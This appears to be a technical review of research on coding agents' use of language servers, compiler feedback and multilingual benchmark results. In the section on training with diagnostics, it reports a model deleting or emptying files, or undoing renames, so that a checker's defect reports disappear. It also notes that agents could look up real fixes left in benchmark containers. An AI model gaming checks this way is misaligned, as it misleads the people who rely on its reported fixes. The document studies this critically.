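Given a free choice and no instruction to use the server, the models used it 45% to 57% of the time on this task, which suited it. This contradicts the claim in Xu's conclusion that every model defaults to `grep`. But Opus's precision was the same as with text search alone, and it used 19% more tokens.

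Xu suggests that agents prefer text search because training data contains many examples of people running `grep` and almost none of programs sending language-server requests. Text search also works in any repository and returns results at once. Xu did not test these explanations. Some developers try to change agents' preference with written rules. Spryker's *Language Server for Claude Code CLI*, a guide from a maker of e-commerce software, instructs Claude to try the language server before any text search. Opus's response to a similar instruction suggests that such rules may not be enough. Xu instead proposes training models to choose the right tool.

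### One reference instead of fourteen

Before testing renames, Xu found that language servers can miss many of a function's references. The function `to_native_string` had 15 references, but python-lsp-server returned only five. Pyright returned 14 once it had opened the project's other files. Until then, the same request returned only the function's definition.

The renamed e-mail field shows why. A server can find a definition by following the import line in `invoice.py` to `customer.py`. To find references, it has to start from `customer.py`, which doesn't mention `invoice.py`. It can only discover the connection by reading `invoice.py`, and pyright doesn't do this until the client opens the file. Waiting 40 seconds didn't help, but opening all the source files did. That added about 15 seconds per run in a project with only 19 source files.

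A similar problem occurred in remeda, a TypeScript library, but the remedy there was to wait. A request for references to a function used across 108 files returned only one at first because the server was still indexing. The full answer was available after about ten seconds.

An incomplete list of references is more dangerous than an error message, because an agent that receives only one reference to a function can reasonably conclude that no other file uses it. To reduce this risk, Serena, an open-source toolkit that connects agents to language servers, builds an index in advance and waits for some servers to finish loading before it requests references.

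### Renaming across files

Xu then had the agent rename six helper functions in the requests library, each used in two to six files. Pyright had a complete index for these tests. One version of the server tool returned only locations, and another also returned the line at each location and two lines on either side.

| Search tool | Renames completed | Share of files fully updated |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 1.00 | 1.000 |
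| Server, locations only | 0.67 | 0.930 |
| Server, with surrounding lines | 0.83 | 0.958 |

When the tool returned the surrounding lines along with each location, the agent read 3.2 files per run, compared with 15.2 for locations alone and 4.3 for text search. It also used 19% fewer tokens than with locations alone. These savings are a good reason to include the surrounding lines in such a tool.

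The remaining gap between the better server tool and text search seems to come from one comment. Both server versions failed to complete the rename of `default_hooks` because a comment still contained the old name, and pyright does not count comments as references. Failing the same one of six renames every time would produce a completion rate of 0.83. Xu checked for leftovers partly by searching the text for the old name, so the comment counted as a failed rename. A stale comment is worth fixing, but it would not break a build or a test.

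The abstract gives a failure rate of three quarters for the version with locations only, but the final table gives one third. The table is the safer source, because the higher figure may date from before Xu fixed the index. The limitations section also seems out of date, since it describes the edit tests as not run and TypeScript as untested, although the paper reports results for both.

Xu also did not test the protocol's rename request, which returns all the edits at once, so the agent had to find the references and change each one itself. OpenDev and Copilot CLI offer this one-step rename. It would avoid missed calls if the index is complete, but OpenDev's version leaves comments and strings unchanged, so it would presumably fail on `default_hooks` as well.

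In six smaller tests, the agent had to fix a real bug in a single file of the requests library. It succeeded in 83% of attempts with text search alone, 58% with a free choice of tools, and 75% when told to use the language server first. With two or three attempts at each bug, these differences amount to a few runs.

All the edit tests were in Python, and the agent had no diagnostics and could not run code. In Go or Rust, an agent that missed a call during a rename could build the project and read the compiler's error. Text search may therefore have a smaller advantage in these renames when the agent compiles its work.

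### Ambiguous names or the programming language?

Xu repeated the reference-listing task in two TypeScript projects, remeda and the web framework hono. The language server's benefit differed more between these two projects than between Python and TypeScript.

| Project | Language | Precision of text search | F1, text search | F1, server | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| requests | Python | 0.76 | 0.706 | 0.778 | +0.072 |
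| remeda | TypeScript | 1.00 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.000 |
| hono | TypeScript | 0.51 | 0.451 | 0.697 | +0.245 |

Remeda's functions have distinctive names, so text search returned no false matches and the server could not improve on it. In hono, Xu deliberately chose functions with common names such as `html` and `stream`, which also occur in comments, strings and tests. The server raised F1 most there and cut token use by 12%, because the agent had fewer false matches to read. Within hono, the F1 gain was 0.550 for `parseAccept`, where only 7% of the text matches were correct, and zero for `decodeBase64`, where all were correct.

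Xu concludes that the ambiguity of names determines the benefit, regardless of language. The two TypeScript projects do show that knowing the language is not enough to predict it. The stronger claim, that language doesn't matter, does not follow, because the way Xu scored the task builds in much of the pattern. F1 is calculated as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the server's precision is always 1.00 and recall is 0.66 with either tool, the formula predicts gains of 0.09 for requests, 0.00 for remeda and 0.22 for hono. These are close to the 0.07, 0.00 and 0.25 that Xu measured. If the server improves only precision, the gain must be largest where text search is least precise.

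A language could still affect how much a server helps by making the server's results more or less complete. In Python, python-lsp-server found a third of the references to one function, and pyright found nearly all of them. Servers for languages with mandatory types may do better still, because the types specify what kind of object each variable holds. Xu's test cannot detect such a difference if the server being tested also supplies the correct answers, as pyright did for requests.

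The programming language might also affect how ambiguous names are. Go programs often give methods on different types the same short name, such as `Close` or `String`, and Java programs overload methods. Text search could return more irrelevant matches in such code, which would make a language server more useful. This is a guess, since Xu tested no Go, Java or Rust. Three small projects, which the models had probably all seen in training, are not enough evidence to tell whether a server would help more in one language than in another.

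### SWE-Master's navigation tool

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin, tested a language server on whole repair tasks. The researchers added a navigation tool based on pyright to an agent that already had a shell and a file editor. The tool finds definitions, references and callers, lists the symbols in a file, and searches for symbols across the project. It does not return diagnostics. A parser between the model and the server converts the protocol's messages into a simpler form.

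They ran two open-weight models with and without the tool on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 Python projects.

| Model | Resolve rate without tool | With tool | Average turns without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 68.4% | 70.4% | 82.0 | 77.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.2% | 67.6% | 97.3 | 94.4 |

Chance could explain either of the two gains, which are ten tasks and seven. If two runs disagreed on about 12% of tasks, as SWE-agent's repeated runs did, the standard error of each difference would be √60 ≈ 8 tasks. The combined gain is 17 tasks, with a standard error of about 11, so a small benefit is likely but far from certain. The agents also needed fewer turns with both models, which also suggests a benefit.

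Song and colleagues then trained their own model to use the navigation tool, on examples that two stronger models produced. Its resolve rate barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.0%, but it used 23.7% fewer input tokens and 17.5% fewer turns. They acknowledge that the extra training explains part of the reduction, but measuring how much would have required a comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training and no navigation tool.

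The researchers also describe one task in detail, a bug in the Python library xarray where a method changed the original data instead of a copy. An OpenHands agent with text search spent four steps reading one function in pieces, and failed after 91 steps. The agent with the navigation tool followed a definition to a method that returned the original object, and fixed the bug in 57 steps. The two agents ran in different scaffolds and the researchers chose the example, so it shows how navigation can help but not how often it does.

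These savings do not necessarily conflict with Xu's finding that strong models use more tokens with a language server. In Xu's study, Opus needed about three searches to locate a file in a small library whose issues named the function. Song and colleagues' agents had more searching to save, because they worked for 80 to 110 turns, often in much larger projects, and had to understand the fault as well as find it.

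Song and colleagues tested only Python, but they call a switch to Java or C++ "plug-and-play" because, they say, only the server program and its start command need replacing. That may be true of their code, but a Java server would also have to load the project's build files and dependencies before it could answer correctly.

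## Does feedback from compilers and type checkers raise success?

Compiler feedback gets many more programs to compile. In a 2026 experiment with seven models writing Rust, it also more than doubled the share of programs that passed their tests. Its effect on the resolve rate (the share of repository tasks an agent completes) is much less certain, because few experiments have removed the feedback while keeping the rest of the agent the same.

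Improving one of these outcomes may not improve the next. For example, a C program with an empty `main` function compiles but would fail almost any test.

### Sixteen models and a C compiler

In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave the C compiler gcc to 16 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on 699 tasks from RosettaCode, a website that collects solutions to the same problems in many programming languages. The tasks include splitting a number into prime factors and listing the files in a directory. Each solution fits in one file.

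Each model first wrote one program per task without a compiler. In a second run, gcc compiled the program. If compilation failed, the model received its code and the error message and tried again, for up to five attempts in total. The table shows eight of the models. The last column gives the share of failures that disappeared, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Parameters | Compiles, no feedback | Compiles, with gcc | Failures removed |
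|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 2 | 135 million | 2.9% | 12.7% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 32.9% | 38.2% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 52.9% | 72.1% | 41% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 18.0% | 97.4% | 97% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 48.4% | 73.7% | 49% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 84.7% | 98.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 90.3% | 98.0% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 92.0% | 99.9% | 99% |

Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that the gain in the share of programs that compiled, which ranged from 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, did not depend on model size. But a model that already compiles 92% of its programs can gain only eight points. The larger models benefited much more from the compiler when measured by the share of compilation failures removed. The six models with at least 12 billion parameters removed at least 66% of their failures, while the seven with 3 billion or fewer removed at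 most 41%.

The small Qwen model is the exception, and its large gain probably has little to do with C. Its second attempt differed from its first by 338 lines on average and shared almost no text with it. The first prompt asked for code only, while the retry prompt asked for a marked code block, which the researchers' program needed to separate code from other text. The model may have just put its answer in the right format the second time.

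The comparison also favours the compiler because the models had five attempts with it and only one without. For example, when Llama 3.3 used gcc, 656 of its 699 first attempts compiled, and 40 of the remaining 43 tasks compiled on the second attempt. If the first failures had been pure chance, a retry without any error message would have compiled about 94% of those 43, which is also 40. Some tasks are harder than others, so a blind retry would probably have done worse, but the experiment didn't measure how much worse. Kjellberg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving both versions five attempts.

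The compiler helped most with errors that its messages describe clearly. The researchers counted errors only on the tasks where the models improved most. On those tasks, calls to undefined functions and missing `main` functions fell by 87%, and syntax errors by 75%. Programs in the wrong language, usually Python, fell by only 44%. When gcc receives Python, it reports a string of C syntax errors but not that the language is wrong. All these reductions would be smaller over the full 699 tasks.

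The researchers did not run tests, but they checked the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 for each version. The number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, while fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the improvement was in programs that now compiled and did part of what the task required.

### From compiling to passing tests

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) measured both outcomes in Rust with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.3 Codex and a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. One set of tasks was to translate C libraries into Rust. The other was to write small command-line programs using library functions that had recently changed, so the models' training data could be out of date.

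The models wrote files or edits, and a fixed program compiled the result and returned any errors, so the models were not working as autonomous agents. The unit tests were used only for scoring. The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from the published results.

| Task | Outcome | No feedback | Errors after each full attempt | Errors while writing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
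| C to Rust | compiles | 37.8% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| C to Rust | passes tests | 24.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Changed libraries | compiles | 30.5% | 77.1% | 86.4% |
| Changed libraries | passes tests | 28.3% | 69.3% | 73.6% |

Ordinary compiler feedback raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 25 percentage points on the translations and 41 on the changed libraries. The gain seems to come from more programs compiling. Among programs that compiled, the share that passed was slightly lower with feedback, falling from 65% to 61% on the translations and from 93% to 90% on the changed libraries. These shares would have fallen much further if the models had got programs to compile by removing functionality.

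As in the C experiment, the version without feedback had only one attempt, while the other versions had up to 20 on translations and 15 on changed libraries. Some of the gain may therefore come from retrying until something compiles. A compiler can help even if the model never reads its messages, because it shows which attempt to keep. To measure what the messages add, an experiment would have to let the model retry just as often but tell it only that compilation had failed.

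### Checking unfinished code

In the last column of the table, the compiler also checks the program while the model is still writing it. An ordinary compiler would reject unfinished code because of its missing brackets, so Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues first complete the code automatically. Suppose the model has written this much of a Rust function:

```rust
fn summary(text: &mut String) -> String {
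    let head = &text[..4];
    text.clear();
    let urgent = head.
```

The function already contains an error. The variable `head` is a borrowed view of the first four bytes of `text`, and Rust does not allow a program to change `text` before its last use of that view. The third line clears `text`, and the fourth uses `head`. Until the model wrote the dot, `head` could still have been the start of a longer name, but now no continuation can make the function valid. The system finds the error as follows.

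1. It takes the latest text from the model, which continues writing in the meantime.
2. A program called a sealor turns the text into a complete function. It keeps finished statements, reduces the unfinished one to the part that it can check, and closes the open brackets. Where a value is missing, it inserts a placeholder that fits any type.
3. The standard Rust compiler checks the completed function.
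4. The system moves the error positions back to the model's own text and discards errors that exist only because the text is unfinished.
5. If an error remains, the model stops, receives its partial program with the error message, and starts again. Otherwise it continues.

Here the compiler would receive:

```rust
fn summary(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let head = &text[..4];
    text.clear();
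    &head;
    hole()
}
```

The sealor has replaced the unfinished line with a bare use of `head` and added the placeholder `hole()` as the return value. The compiler reports the conflict between the second and third lines. The model can then copy the four bytes into a new string before clearing the text.

The sealor must not cause false alarms, because the model would throw away good code in response. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues state this requirement formally. Let *L* be the set of valid programs, *c* the unfinished text, *w* a possible continuation and *S*(*c*) the completed version. A sealor is complete if

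there is a *w* such that *cw* ∈ *L* ⟹ *S*(*c*) ∈ *L*.

Completeness requires the compiler to accept the completed version whenever the text can still become a valid program. Soundness, the converse, requires the compiler to reject the completed version whenever the text can no longer become one. No method can guarantee both for a language with rich enough rules, so the researchers aim for completeness everywhere and soundness only at some points, since a later check can still catch a missed error. For a small language modelled on Rust, they proved completeness in general and soundness immediately after a finished statement, and checked the proofs in Lean, a proof checker. For full Rust they give informal arguments.

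In 961 faulty files, early checks typically reported an error three lines after the place that the compiler would eventually mark, compared with 89 lines when the check waited for the end of the file. The early reports also listed fewer errors, 5.5 on average instead of 13.8, because the model had not yet built more code on its mistake. With early checks, feedback added 135 seconds to each task instead of 233.

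Success rose much less. Reporting errors early raised the average test pass rate by 2.6 points on translations and 4.3 on the changed libraries. Kimi K2.7 gained 14 points on translations and GLM 5.2 gained 18 on the libraries, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained less than two on either. Three of the 14 results got worse, including the small Qwen model's on the changed libraries, which fell from 48.3% to 41.7%. The researchers observed that weaker models often repeated the same faulty beginning after a restart.

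Early checks are least useful for undefined names, because the missing function may be defined later in the file. The system has to ignore such errors until the model finishes. This could be a serious limit in repository work. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) attributes 43.7% of agents' common compilation errors to a poor understanding of how a project is organised, which led to wrong names, scopes and paths.

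### The wording of the message

A compiler can identify a problem correctly and still give a model little information it can use. In *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks*, Deo, Campanoni and McMichen (2026) studied optimisation remarks, which explain why a compiler could not make code faster. These remarks concern valid code rather than errors, but the experiment shows how much a message's content can matter.

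The researchers asked Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, to rewrite short loops from a standard set of 151 so that the compiler could generate code that processes several array elements at once. An attempt succeeded if the compiler generated such code and the rewritten loop still produced the same results in tests. The researchers ran 100 trials per loop in each configuration and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is.

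At a temperature of 0.8, remarks from the Clang compiler raised the success rate from 0.80% to 2.68%, and those from Intel's compiler raised it from 2.38% to 6.95%. The model still failed more than nine times in ten. Some remarks helped much more than others, as these changes in success rate show:

| Remark | Temperature 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang, unsafe dependency | −0.1 points | +4.5 | +6.3 |
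| Clang, array bounds | +7.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Clang, library call or instruction | 0.0 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Hand-written, write after read | +45.0 | +40.8 | +35.2 |
| Hand-written, read after write | 0.0 | +50.0 | +59.0 |
| Hand-written, write after write | 0.0 | +9.0 | +7.0 |

Clang's dependency remark gives only "unsafe dependent memory operations in loop". The hand-written version named the two conflicting array accesses, gave their lines and columns, and suggested storing one value in a temporary variable, which is close to the solution. The large gains therefore show that a small model can follow specific advice, but not how much of the improvement came from the precise diagnosis and how much from the suggested fix.

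The evidence that vague remarks do harm is weaker. Deo and colleagues single out a Clang remark about values the compiler could not combine across a loop, after which the model often broke the program's logic. Yet on average that remark raised the success rate by 0 to 1.2 points, and the losses in the table are three points or less. Vague remarks probably mislead the model on some loops, but overall they were mostly just unhelpful.

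Deo and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the compiler's messages, not the model. Results from one small model are too little evidence for that, since a stronger model might work out the conflict from the code itself. Deo's later thesis, *How the Temperature Sweep Can Help Design Compiler Diagnostics* (2026), proposes rating messages automatically by how well they explain a fault and how well they point to a fix.

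### What a clean build can miss

Code can pass a type checker and still do the wrong thing. Suppose an agent repairs the invoice code from the first section by replacing `c.email` with `c.name` instead of `c.contact`. Both fields hold text, so mypy would accept the change, and the Go and Rust compilers would accept its equivalent. Every invoice would then show the customer's name where the address should be.

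Errors that the compiler did not catch limited even the best results in the Rust experiment. With early feedback, 97.4% of Claude Opus 4.8's translations compiled, but only 62.3% passed their tests, so about a third compiled but failed their tests.

Tests also miss some faults, particularly violations of a project's own rules. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Some changes printed to the console where the project forbids it, imported a web route into the data layer, or added a command without the required test. Nine free analysis tools, with no project-specific rules, together found 8 of the 31.

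The Rust build and Clippy, Rust's linter, found six of the ten Rust defects. Three were forbidden dependencies that created a cycle between packages, which Rust does not allow. A broken rename and a use of the standard library in a package that excludes it also failed to compile. The sixth was unsafe code in a project whose settings forbid it. The compiler could enforce these rules because the developers had expressed them in the build.

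Pylint, a Python linter, found a function whose callers did not pass a newly required argument. Ruff, ESLint, PMD and two C++ tools found nothing. Most of the 23 missed defects broke conventions that exist only in a project's documentation or its developers' habits, and no general tool has rules for them.

The count of eight slightly understates what compilers can do, because Wynter built only the Rust projects for this comparison and notes that a Java build would have caught another broken rename. The count is also weak evidence about ordinary bugs, since Wynter chose the defects to test CodeAssure, a commercial checker that already had the projects' rules. CodeAssure found all 31, and Wynter works for the company that makes it.

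### Training on diagnostics

Diagnostics can also help during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from a numerical reward. For code, the reward usually depends on passing tests, but *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) points out that this is coarse, because a program that cannot be parsed and one that runs but fails every test both receive zero.

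Researchers have used compiler feedback with code models for several years. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes RLTF, a 2023 method that uses the compiler's error messages and the locations of the errors to give the model more detailed feedback than a single pass or fail.

Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, extends the idea to agents by rewarding each step. After step *t*, the system records three quantities: the number of diagnostics *D*, a safety score *S* for the planned edit, and the server's confidence *A* that it has found the code the agent meant. It combines them into a score for the current state of the project:

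Φₜ = −w_D Dₜ + w_S Sₜ + w_A Aₜ

The reward is the change in this score, minus a penalty if the tool reports an error such as an ambiguous target:

rₜ = γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁ − w_E Eₜ

Here *E* is 1 if such an error occurs and 0 otherwise, the *w* terms are weights, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. In Zhang's example, γ is 1 and an agent previews a rename that cuts the diagnostics from five to two. The edit becomes safe to apply, so *S* rises from 0 to 1, and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is

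0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924.

In a second example, nothing improves and the edit conflicts with the existing files, so the agent receives −0.5.

This design handles unfinished changes better than SWE-agent's rule of reverting edits. If γ is 1 and no tool errors occur, the rewards for a whole task sum to the final score minus the initial one, because the intermediate scores cancel. An agent that renamed a field would lose 0.5 when the invoice code broke and regain 0.5 when it repaired that code. This works only if every diagnostic count covers both files. When the scope changes between two steps, Zhang's system gives no reward or penalty for diagnostics, so an agent that checked only the edited file would get no penalty for breaking the other one.

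If a reward counts diagnostics, a model can also raise it by deleting the code that causes them. Wynter's experiment involved no training, but it suggests that this risk is real. When CodeAssure reported the planted defects but did not check for deleted files, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got rid of the defect by deleting or emptying an added file, or by undoing a rename, in 29 of 125 runs. When CodeAssure also checked for deleted files, the model did so in two. Zhang intends the reward to supplement one for completing the task, but that would help only if the task reward depends on the deleted feature.

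Zhang used pyright to build the tools for Python but did not train a model with them. Zhang proves that the same inputs give the same record, and that the reward is never negative when none of the measured quantities gets worse. No one has yet tested whether an agent trained this way would resolve more tasks.

### Do stronger models still benefit?

The Rust results do not suggest that compiler feedback becomes less useful as models improve. On translations, feedback after each full attempt raised the test pass rate by 29 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 22 points for the small Qwen model. On the changed libraries, the gains were 42 and 38 points. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the C experiment showed that it is also better at repairing them. Feedback can also reveal that a library function changed after a model's training ended, which even a strong model could not have learned from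 its training data.

Wynter's study gives a rough idea of how often newer models leave errors in small repairs that a compiler could have caught before they finished. The agents could not build the projects, and Wynter later built 851 repairs that had removed the planted defect. Fifty did not compile, all in Rust or C++. They made up 13% of the Rust repairs and 5% of the C++ repairs. Most of the failures came from the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but nine of the 125 repairs that Claude Fable 5.1 made with CodeAssure's help also failed to compile.

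The same study suggests that stronger models still benefit when feedback contains something they can't easily work out. With CodeAssure's reports, the share of runs with a repair that compiled and kept the feature rose by 43 percentage points for Haiku, 45 for Sonnet and 48 for Fable. These gains include the effect of different instructions and, in some runs, a second session. They also depend on the checker having the project's rules, so a compiler would not have produced them.

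For whole repository tasks, the evidence is still thin. SWE-agent's edit check added three points in 2024, which could be chance. Pyrefly's developers tested their Python type checker with agents on SWE-bench Verified and on a benchmark of their own. They found that frequent checks kept the models on track, and that even a report of zero errors helped by reducing repeated searching. When the checker ran only once at the end, the models never went back to fix anything. If that holds more widely, a scaffold that provides the right diagnostics too late can gain nothing from them.

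*CheckerBench* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison of agents with and without feedback. Agents had to write programs that detect faults in other code, and one version withheld the output of builds and of the analyser that ran their programs. Pass rates were substantially lower in that version. But the full version ran at a different time, with a different context limit and different tool access, and the researchers warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. The analyser's output also showed agents whether their programs worked, which makes it more like a test result than a type error.

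Kiro reports that agents ran 29% fewer commands after they were given the editor's diagnostics, mainly because they needed fewer builds and tests. The figure comes from comparing several days of use before and after the change, so other differences may have contributed. An agent that runs fewer commands also does not necessarily complete more tasks.

The gains of 25 and 41 points in the Rust experiment come from comparing a model that gets compiler errors with one that never sees any. They are a poor guide to what adding an edit check would achieve for an agent with a shell, which can usually run the compiler anyway. If the agent already runs `cargo check` before it finishes, an edit check mainly shows it the errors sooner. In the Rust experiment, seeing errors sooner added 2.6 and 4.3 points.

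## How far do scores differ between languages, and does the scaffold change the order?

In 2026, a model's scores in its best and worst languages can still differ by 20 to 30 percentage points on the same benchmark with the same scaffold. But Python, which led by a wide margin in early 2025, now often ranks in the middle. The order of the languages changes a lot between benchmarks, probably because the tasks differ. It changes less when the same tasks run in another scaffold, with a few large exceptions.

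### Scores in 2026

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the same 350 repair tasks in the same scaffold, a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw. Of these tasks, 300 came from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python, and 50 were Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model had one attempt per task. The last column averages the published scores.

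| Language | Tasks | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 93.0% | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| Java | 43 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| C and C++ | 42 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| Python | 50 | 78.0% | 82.0% | 68.4% |
| PHP | 43 | 74.4% | 76.7% | 68.3% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 79.1% | 81.4% | 66.6% |
| Ruby | 44 | 70.5% | 68.2% | 64.7% |
| Go | 42 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 52.8% |

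Rust or Java came first and Go came last with every model. The largest gaps are too big to be due to chance. With GPT 5.5, for example, Rust led Go by 31 points, with a standard error of about 8. Smaller differences mean little, since a single task is worth about two points. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all eleven attempted the same 42 Go tasks, and a few unusually hard ones would lower every model's Go score.

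A model trained for *SWE-Trail* (2026) shows the same pattern on SWE-bench Multilingual, scoring 75.2% in Rust, 72.9% in Java, 61.1% in TypeScript and 37.3% in Go. The tasks are again the same, and some languages have as few as 12.

Some published scores on SWE-bench Multilingual are probably too high. Zheng and colleagues found that its containers still held each project's later Git history, including the real fix, which an agent could look up. The code that built the containers had removed this history only from Python projects. When the researchers removed it from the other projects too, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points on the 300 tasks, Kimi K2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. Their standard runs exclude the history, but comparisons that include it favour the other languages over Python.

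Models also score lower in Go than in Python on a separate set of tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) has results for 60 tasks in each language, and Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 36.1% in Python and 15.0% in Go. Four other models scored 10 to 14 points lower in Go, though their confidence intervals overlap.

The order of languages is different on much larger tasks. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on implementing enhancement proposals, the design documents in which large projects plan new features. The developers' own implementations changed about 5,500 lines on average. The best of 28 combinations of six models and five scaffolds resolved only 14 of the 100 tasks, so the share of new-feature tests passed is more informative than the resolve rate. That share averaged 48.5% in C and C++, 46.3% in Rust, 31.7% in Python, 21.7% in TypeScript, 13.5% in Go and 6.0% in Java.

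Java, which came second in OpenClaw, is last here. Peng and colleagues conclude that current agents are more capable in Python, C, C++ and Rust, but the tasks are too uneven to support this. C and C++ together have seven tasks, and Rust has eight. Fourteen of the 36 Java tasks come from OpenJDK, which averages 7.7 million lines of code. The language labels are also rough, because each task takes its project's label. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, supplies 18 of the 25 tasks labelled Python, although much of its core is in C.

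The way tests run may also lower Java's score. If one test calls a method that the agent has not written, the whole test file can fail to compile in Java, Go and Rust, whereas in Python the other tests can still pass.

### The gap of 2025

The differences were far wider in early 2025. On *Multi-SWE-bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with MSWE-agent (ByteDance Seed's port of SWE-agent) resolved 45.8% of Python tasks, 23.4% of Java tasks and less than 12% of tasks in each other language. The Python tasks, which are the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, were easier than the rest.

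Annotators estimated how long a developer would need for each task. ByteDance Seed counts a task as easy if the estimate is at most 15 minutes, medium if it is up to an hour, and hard if it is longer. Only 45 of the 500 Python tasks are hard, compared with 241 of the 356 JavaScript tasks. A fairer comparison would give every language Python's mix of difficulties, which is 38.8% easy, 52.2% medium and 9.0% hard:

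adjusted score = 0.388 × easy score + 0.522 × medium score + 0.090 × hard score

For Java, where Claude resolved 44.4% of easy tasks, 27.7% of medium ones and no hard ones, this gives

0.388 × 44.4 + 0.522 × 27.7 + 0.090 × 0 = 31.7%.

The table applies the same calculation to all the languages in MSWE-agent.

| Language | Tasks | Share hard | Score, all tasks | Score, easy tasks | Adjusted score |
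|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 500 | 9% | 45.8% | 61.9% | 45.8% |
| Java | 128 | 28% | 23.4% | 44.4% | 31.7% |
| C++ | 129 | 33% | 11.6% | 28.6% | 17.3% |
| TypeScript | 224 | 29% | 11.2% | 20.8% | 13.1% |
| C | 128 | 34% | 8.6% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Rust | 239 | 20% | 6.7% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Go | 428 | 31% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| JavaScript | 356 | 68% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 4.3% |

The adjustment removes about 8 points of the 22-point gap between Python and Java, but only about one point of the 40-point gap between Python and Go. On easy tasks alone, Python still leads Go by 51 points. JavaScript has only ten easy tasks, so its adjusted score is unreliable. Claude resolved none of the ten with MSWE-agent and three with MopenHands, the port of OpenHands.

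Tasks with the same difficulty label differ in size between languages. The developers' fix for an easy Python task changed an average of 5 lines in one file, compared with 27 lines in 2.7 files for Go and 319 lines in 3.3 files for Rust. ByteDance Seed attributes the large Rust patches to repetitive edits, which may take a person little time. An agent that overlooks one of the files can still fail the task, as with the renamed e-mail field. The Python tasks also had different annotators from the other languages, so "15 minutes" may not mean exactly the same thing in each language.

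Grading also differed between languages. Easy Go tasks had an average of 2,181 tests that had to keep passing, compared with 116 for easy Python tasks. This cannot fully explain the gap in scores, because easy C++ tasks had only 45 such tests and Claude still scored far lower on them than on Python.

Several of the language scores on *Multi-SWE-bench* depend mostly on a single project each. GitHub's command-line tool supplies 397 of the 428 Go tasks, the web framework Svelte supplies 272 of the 356 JavaScript tasks, and the component library Material UI supplies 174 of the 224 TypeScript tasks. A low Go score may therefore show only that agents did badly on GitHub's tool.

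The size of the fixes may help explain why Python's lead is so much smaller in the OpenClaw results. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixes change an average of 1.3 files in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, but 4.9 in *Multi-SWE-bench*. Models also improved greatly between the two experiments, so the smaller gap cannot be attributed to the tasks alone.

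### When the scaffold changes the order

The most striking reversal between scaffolds in *Multi-SWE-bench* involves TypeScript and Rust. With MSWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 11.2% of TypeScript tasks (25) and 6.7% of Rust tasks (16). With MopenHands, it resolved 2.2% of TypeScript tasks (5) and 15.9% of Rust tasks (38). These changes are far larger than chance would produce.

The TypeScript figure looks like the result of a technical fault. Eight of the nine models scored between 0% and 2.2% on TypeScript in MopenHands, including several that did much better in MSWE-agent. The exception was the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 11.6%. It resolved 13 of the 72 easy tasks, while its successor resolved 2. Claude is unlikely to have become so much worse at TypeScript in one release. Since most of the tasks come from Material UI, a problem with that project could have caused most of the drop.

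Automatic checks probably didn't cause the reversal, because neither port is known to have run a compiler after edits. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) also reports technical trouble with MopenHands. It used both ports on other benchmarks but left MopenHands out of its SWE-bench Pro tests because of "persistent integration issues".

In MSWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3 reversed the usual order of Python and Java, resolving 11.7% of Java tasks but only 4.2% of Python tasks (21 tasks). In MagentLess, the port of the fixed-step system Agentless, it resolved 7.0% of Java tasks and 41.0% of Python tasks (205 tasks). The model is evidently better at Python than its MSWE-agent score suggests. It probably had trouble operating MSWE-agent, although that would not explain why its Java score wasn't also lower there.

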